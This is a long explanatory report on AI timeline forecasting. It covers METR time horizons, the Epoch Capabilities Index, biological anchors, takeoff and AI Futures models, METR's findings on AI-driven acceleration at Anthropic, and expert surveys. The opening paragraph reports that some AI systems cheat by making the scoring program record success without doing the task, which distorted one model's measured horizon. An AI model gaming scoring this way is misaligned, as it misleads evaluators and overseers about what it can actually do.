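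Some AI systems cheat by making the scoring program record a success when they haven't done the task as intended, which makes the horizon even harder to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, the horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The model was slightly behind Opus 4.6 by the lower figure, but by the higher one it had passed the working month about seven months before the earliest date in the table. It may therefore be impossible to score the forecast even after all the dates have passed.

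One response is to leave out the unreliable measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to a working month and a working year, omits any model with a measured horizon above 16 hours. This is reasonable, but it could make progress look slower than it is. If two equally capable models are near the limit and measurement error puts one of them above it, only the lower score is kept.

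The other response is to build longer tasks, which takes a lot of human work. METR typically uses about four human attempts per task, so a single month-long task would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human working time used in the original study.

METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI would need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

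Adding tasks to a benchmark changes the test, so a model's estimated time horizon can shift even if the model hasn't changed. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

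Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty for AI will keep rising with human time in the same way beyond 30 hours. Even if the pace of progress stays the same, horizons will jump if month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, and stall if they are much harder. A forecaster who saw either result would have trouble telling whether the pace of progress had changed or only the way difficulty rises with task length.

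### A second series and a change of pace

Because METR's measure has reached its limits, a second series with different weaknesses is useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different tests. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. A harder benchmark can therefore replace one that no longer distinguishes between models. However, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index has no outside unit. A score of 150 doesn't mean anything to a manager in the way that a time horizon of an hour does.

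Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Projecting forward to September 2026 gives 166 at the faster rate and between 158 and 159 at the older rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Extrapolating at the faster rate worked well over those thirteen months, but Epoch calculated that rate from data up to December 2025, so only the later months test it independently.

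Picking the right rate in advance was much harder. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, and they turned out too low. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend at the time because it was based on only seven models, although o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain.

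Measurement errors are large enough to justify caution about whether the pace has changed. If two trends start at the same point and one doubles every 196 days while the other doubles every 89, they differ by a factor of about 2.2 after six months and 4.7 after a year. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated the model's horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, a range that also spans a factor of 4.7. One such result could hardly distinguish a year on the fast trend from a year on the slow one. Comparisons between models are more precise than these individual estimates because the models are tested on most of the same tasks, but a forecaster still needs several releases to be confident that the pace has changed.

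A real acceleration can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Part of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Developers could expand this training much faster than their total computing budget when it used only a small share of that budget, but they can't keep doing so once it uses a large share.

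The newest evidence suggests a further acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

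Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

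A clear rise above the trend can be a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the pace of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its old pace. The unreleased models that METR examined don't fit that reading. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) The difference matters a great deal for forecasting because the two can look the same at first. For example, a one-time gain worth a year of progress and a doubling of the pace would each produce two years' worth of progress in the first year. After four years, the jump would have produced five years' worth and the faster pace eight. People outside Anthropic can't check which is happening until it releases the models.

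### From test scores to transformative AI

Even if a forecaster gets the trend's rate right, she still has to connect the measure to transformative AI, and benchmarks provide only a weak connection.

The simplest problem with extending benchmark trends is saturation. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of their release. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the best models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to human experts' 90%. Once scores are that high, a benchmark can't measure further progress.

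Scores are also hard to extrapolate before they reach the ceiling. Todd says he underestimated progress partly because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. At a steady rate of improvement, a score can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly through most of the scale.

A high score can also overstate what a model can do. The model may have seen the answers because test questions got into its training data, a problem called contamination. Developers competing on a benchmark may train for it and neglect the ability it was meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest keeping some tests secret and replacing others every month. Secrecy prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the questions more like real work.

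METR's tasks are closer to real work than exam questions are, but they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they rarely involve other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but it improved at about the same rate on both. Messiness may therefore delay a milestone without stopping the trend.

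METR's time horizons also depend on whose time is measured. The group tested AI on a few real problems from its own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. A task that takes a newcomer a working month might therefore take an experienced employee 9 to 33 hours, so an AI system with a one-month horizon could replace only a few days of that employee's work.

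AI may be further behind on work that requires judgement. METR's November update included open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. If AI has to make such choices to transform research, the trend in checkable tasks could extend to tasks of any length without showing that AI can make them.

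In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that the trend already fails to describe real work. He cites OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI, which show much shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is better evidence about the workplace than any benchmark, but four months is too short to establish a growth rate. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would lower its measured success. If the gap is still widening after a year or two, forecasts based on METR's trend will need a large correction.

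Requiring higher reliability adds a further gap. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as it would if the agent ran the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. Its 99% horizon would then be about one-seventieth of its 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of one month would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours. METR's logistic curve, with the value of β used earlier, gives less than an hour. Neither figure has been measured, and Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, where a handful of faulty tasks could make even a perfect system appear to fail.

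People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two sets of longer tasks, so a 50% success rate is not obviously a low bar for AI. How useful that rate is depends on how hard it is to find the failures. A company with good automatic tests can run an AI system several times and keep whatever passes, but a laboratory that lets AI choose its research programme may need years to discover that the choice was wrong.

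## Models built on computing power and automated research

Extending METR's trend does not show which point on it would count as transformative AI. A straight line also leaves out the possibility that progress will speed up once AI does a large share of AI research, since each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Forecasters build models to address both problems. They choose a threshold for transformative AI and estimate how quickly AI is approaching it. In later models, they also let AI's contribution to research change the pace of progress.

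### Biological anchors

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so several forecasters have used it to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and when computers would match it. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, calls the record of such forecasts surprisingly good compared with what contemporaries would have said. That is generous, since one of these dates passed without human-level AI and the others are still in the future.

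A computer fast enough to run a brain is no use until somebody has trained a system to run on it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the training would take and when a developer could afford it. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because it takes the amount of training from biology. It starts with a brain that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and offers several ways to get from there to a training cost:

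- **A lifetime.** A person reaches adulthood and gains some experience in about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 30 years. The brain does about 10²⁴ operations in that time.
- **A neural network on the scale of the brain.** Cotra used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many examples a much larger one would need. The cost depends on how long the system has to act before it learns whether it did well. It is around 10³⁰ operations if feedback comes within seconds or minutes, and around 10³⁶ if it takes months or years.
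- **The genome.** This version gives the network only about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but makes feedback very slow. It needs about 10³³ operations.
- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems that have ever existed did perhaps 10²⁵ operations a second between them for a billion years, which comes to about 10⁴¹.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP. She also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. Together, these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings a year, or a factor of a thousand every eight years. The forecast date is the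 year when developers can afford the required computation.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a billion dollars bought the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations in 2025, and ignore the limit on spending:

| Anchor | Operations needed | Year developers can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | Before 2025 |
| Network with fast feedback | 10³⁰ | 2033 |
| Genome, or network with medium feedback | 10³³ | 2040 |
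| Network with slow feedback | 10³⁶ | 2048 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2061 |

Because the affordable amount of computation grows exponentially, the dates in the table would move by only about five years if the brain did a hundred times less computation than Cotra thought. The choice of anchor matters more, since the highest requirement is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. Cotra couldn't test which anchor was right, so she weighted them by judgement. She gave the network anchors 65% in total, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She left the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. These weights gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI.

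Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could do the rest of the work itself, and that developers might be able to train it mostly on short tasks.

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that the model is better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. Training an enormous network by trial and error is a crude and expensive way to get intelligence, and researchers may well find a cheaper one. If even the crude way becomes affordable within decades, someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away has to explain what else is missing. A lack of suitable training data is one possible explanation, so the bound is soft. But it depends much less on the anchors being accurate than a forecast of 2040 or 2050 does.

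### When AI does the research

In Cotra's calculation, algorithms improve at a fixed rate until transformative AI arrives, though by then AI would presumably be doing much of the work of improving them. Tom Davidson, who had earlier calculated base rates from the history of AI research, built a takeoff model in 2023 that accounts for AI's contribution to this work.

Davidson's model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He used Cotra's method to estimate how much AGI would require, and his best guess was 10³⁶ operations with 2020's algorithms. He then divided software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over one after another as effective compute grows. His best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of these tasks as to do 20% of them.

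Software improves according to a rule that economists use for technology in general. Write A for the efficiency of the software and R for the research input, meaning the combined work of human researchers, AI systems and the computers that run their experiments:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Automation raises R. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Dividing by A^β accounts for diminishing returns, since researchers make the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. The constant k only sets the units.

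Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. Whether progress speeds up then depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles.

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, after which twice as many researchers work on the next one. If r is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research and takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes 24 months.

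| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but many doublings could happen first. Forecasters call this case a software intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, progress slows unless somebody keeps adding computers. A small difference in r separates the two cases, and r is difficult to measure because nobody has yet run a laboratory without human researchers.

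With Davidson's preferred settings in 2023, the model predicted AGI in about 2040, with roughly three years between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and entering the new data brings the median forecast forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

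### AI 2027's timelines model

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself, came with a forecasting model built mostly by the forecaster Eli Lifland. The model was based on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. It forecast when AI would reach the level of a superhuman coder, which could do the work of a company's whole programming staff if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. One version used a guess at the time horizon such a coder would need and calculated how long AI would take to reach it from the current one.

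The forecast date depended heavily on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project reports that, with typical settings, the coder arrived in September 2028 if horizons kept doubling at a steady pace and in January 2027 if the doubling time shrank.

In June 2025 an outside critic published a long examination of the model and its code. One objection was to the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The critic thought that the modelers had given little reason to expect this shape, and that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly when extended backwards.

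The critic also objected that the forecast date hardly responded to evidence. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling takes five months and the coder is 16 doublings away. The curve reaches the coder in about 41 months. If today's systems are 64 times worse than assumed, which adds six doublings, it takes 45 months. If every doubling took five months, the same mistake would delay the date by 30 months. When very different starting points give nearly the same date, the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

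Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the critic had found several mistakes and some poor communication. They promised to fix most of these and paid the critic $500, but they rejected the broader conclusion and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They defend the curve by arguing that the trend must eventually bend upwards, because AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length and its horizon will then be infinite. That is a fair argument for a bend, but it doesn't justify placing the bend in 2025 or making each doubling 10% shorter than the last.

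The scenario's date didn't come from this model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The timelines forecast came late in the project and mainly explained the team's reasoning, and moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Errors found in the model therefore weakened the published case for 2027 more than they weakened the team's actual reasons.

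Their own later review found a deeper problem than the curve. The 2025 model had left out diminishing returns. If AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast for ever, as though ideas never got harder to find. When the team built a replacement, the typical date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years:

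- about two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before the coder arrives, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because of a bug
- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from counting the computers needed for experiments
- about one year from other changes to the settings, mostly concerning time horizons

Hardly any of this came from new observations of AI. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as other teams test climate models. This case supports their proposal, because thousands of people had read the forecast before its authors discovered what it omitted.

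### The AI Futures Model

The replacement model, published on December 31, 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI becomes what the team calls an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's entire programming staff. The team forecasts this stage by extrapolating METR's time horizons, with growth slowing if companies run short of chips, money or staff, and speeding up as AI helps with research.

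The second stage adds research taste, the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes every human researcher at the company unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches whatever limits exist. One milestone in this stage is a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the team usually means by AGI.

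Taste matters so much because a company has a limited number of computers for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. Once AI writes code almost instantly, writing it even faster gains little. The counterpart of r in this model therefore compares how fast AI's taste improves with how fast ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, so feedback alone isn't enough to make progress accelerate. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

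Some simulated runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stall until more computers are built. Lifland's own December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder was correspondingly wide, with a median of mid-2032, a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their estimates often enough for others to track changes in them. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and all refer to AGI as defined above.

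| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (published with *AI 2027*) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Discussion with another forecaster (Kokotajlo); corrections to the model and signs that AI tools slowed programmers down (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events running behind the scenario (Kokotajlo); early results from the new model (Lifland) |
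| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model complete |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways of setting the coding threshold |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | As for Kokotajlo | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecast revisions of April 2026 drew on both measurement and judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half, because METR had revised its series and new models kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would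 need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

By August the AI Futures Project had become uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. The team added two other methods, one extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the settings for all three. They admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple uplift model before he chose his settings for it.

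The August update also changed the question by assuming that companies would go as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown. Some members of the team had already been assuming this and others may not have been, so comparisons between forecasts from before and after the update are slightly inexact.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every member of the team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Over nineteen months, Lifland's date for AGI had moved four years later and then at least four years earlier. The shift later came largely from repairing a model, and the shift earlier came largely from evidence about one company.

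### Has the feedback started?

That evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. For the models, the cause of the speedup matters more than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

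Lifland and colleagues translate this into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Roughly, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Both inputs are uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Taking 80% of that smaller increase gives a speedup from AI of about 1.3. That would not have been surprising, because the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, according to thezvi, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

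Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of 1.7 by November 2026. The team then kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's figure, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This procedure is correct if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome occurred. But a result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs deserve little trust. The team says it could not reach a strong conclusion about what went wrong. It also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but some of these rely on Anthropic's reports about itself.

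A faster pace also doesn't show that progress can sustain itself. If r is 0.5, new AI tools could still double the rate of progress for a while, but the gain would fade as improvements became harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up research substantially before returns are high enough for progress to sustain itself. If the acceleration continues over the next year or two without a matching rise in computing power, that would distinguish self-sustaining progress from a temporary gain.

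METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, Infobae reports, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

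The laboratories' own measures of automation point in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence because the companies are reporting on themselves. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity isn't the same as company progress.

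AI can speed up some research tasks much more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work AI can help with and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. Making the first half 12 times as fast shortens the project to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of its former length, which is a speedup of 1.85. Even if automation cut the time for that half to zero, the speedup would be only 2.

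In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who now works at METR, reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

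Some people who take the acceleration seriously think the AI Futures team's forecasts go too far. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others now treat superintelligence that year as the default. Naam rejects the forecasts more thoroughly, based on his workplace data from OpenAI and Google. He used little from Anthropic because it has not released comparably detailed data. His evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies, so neither side has the data to test its view at the companies where the other's evidence is strongest.

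### Measured inputs and guesses

All these models mix measurements with numbers that somebody had to choose. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

| Model | Mostly measured | Guesses that dominate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Hardware prices, past training costs, gains from better algorithms | Which anchor applies, and how slow the feedback in training is |
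| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | The same, plus past returns to research | The training requirement for AGI, and the gap between partial and full automation |
| *AI 2027*'s timelines model (2025) | METR's time horizons | The shape of the curve, and how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time horizons, past growth in computing power | The horizon needed to automate coding, and how quickly research taste improves |
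| AI Futures update (November 2026) | Anthropic's scores on its own index | The share of the acceleration due to AI, and how good AI's research taste already is |

The guessed inputs in these models are usually about the future or about things that are hard to observe, so measuring the other inputs better doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried changing only his curve for time horizons, from one that bends upward to a steady one. His date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed a four-month doubling time, the date moved earlier again, to 2030.

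The uplift method from August has only three inputs, so anyone can check how much each one matters. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra output that AI provides, doubles at a steady rate:

months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra output doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date in spring 2028. The present uplift is in principle the easiest of the three to measure, but estimates differ widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. With an uplift of 1.04,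 the formula gives spring 2030, and with 4 it gives September 2027.

The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. It comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. Kokotajlo has said that he would rather extrapolate a series of careful uplift studies, one every six months for several years, than any trend in time horizons, but nobody has collected such a series.

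## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

A few people chose most of the guessed parameter values in the models of AI research. A survey or panel instead collects the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, partly in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the respondents know something about the future of AI and don't all make the same mistake.

### The early record

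In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years after they were made.

This is a poor result for the experts, but it doesn't prove that they knew nothing. Non-experts read what experts write and may have copied their dates. People who publish a date for human-level AI are also an unusual group, since researchers who have no idea when it will come rarely say so. A survey reduces this selection bias by asking everyone in a defined group.

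Choosing whom to survey is hard. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under its older, less demanding definition, by about 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents were on a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who think AGI is impossible seldom attend those. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022. It didn't arrive by then, but that would happen nine times in ten if the 10% was right, so the poll can't be scored on that result.

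### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden jumps in technology, has surveyed researchers four times. It writes to all recent authors at leading AI conferences whose addresses it can find. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 authors from two conferences (21%) replied to the 2016 survey. Since 2023 the group has drawn on five conferences and a journal.

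| Answers collected | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts announced the newest figures in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but respondents had answered in December 2024, before most of the progress that the previous sections describe. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake.

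AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. A low rate could bias the forecasts if the researchers who didn't reply would have given different dates. To limit this bias, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

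The known gaps in the sample mostly suggest that a complete survey would give earlier dates. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the surveyed conferences, and these people may well expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. People who worry about AI safety are probably keener to take part, which could make the survey's dates too early. But only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about the social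 effects of smarter-than-human machines.

A larger sample wouldn't do much to correct errors that respondents share. Suppose each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average answer of N people then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't change. If ρ is 0.5, going from 352 respondents to 2,778 reduces the error variance by only about 0.25 per cent. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same results, so their errors are surely correlated. A big survey gives a precise estimate of what researchers think, but not necessarily of when HLMI will arrive.

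### From answers to a date

Respondents don't give a complete probability curve, so the published dates depend partly on how analysts fill in the rest. Some respondents give the chance of HLMI within set numbers of years. Others give the number of years until the chance reaches set levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. The two methods should agree, but AI Impacts has found that answers are sensitive to how the question is framed. People's answers tend to imply later dates when they supply the probability than when they supply the year.

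Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three points, then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps require judgement. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass exactly through three points, and there is more than one way to combine differing forecasts.

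A hypothetical example shows why the second step matters. If half of a group gave HLMI a 95% chance by 2050 and the other half gave it 5%, the average would be 50%, and the headline would be that researchers expect even odds, though none of them do. Real respondents' answers are spread more evenly, but AI Impacts also stresses how much individuals disagree, which a single date doesn't show.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who thinks a war or a long halt to AI development is likely should therefore give an earlier date in the survey than she would without that assumption. Under the same assumption, the combined 2023 answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

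### What the gap between the two questions shows

In 2022, researchers expected HLMI in 38 years and full automation of labour in 142, which is 3.7 times as long. The ratio was 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024, so researchers have not become more consistent, even though the gap between the two dates shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Asking about occupations instead of tasks seems to multiply the expected wait by about four, whatever researchers think of the latest progress.

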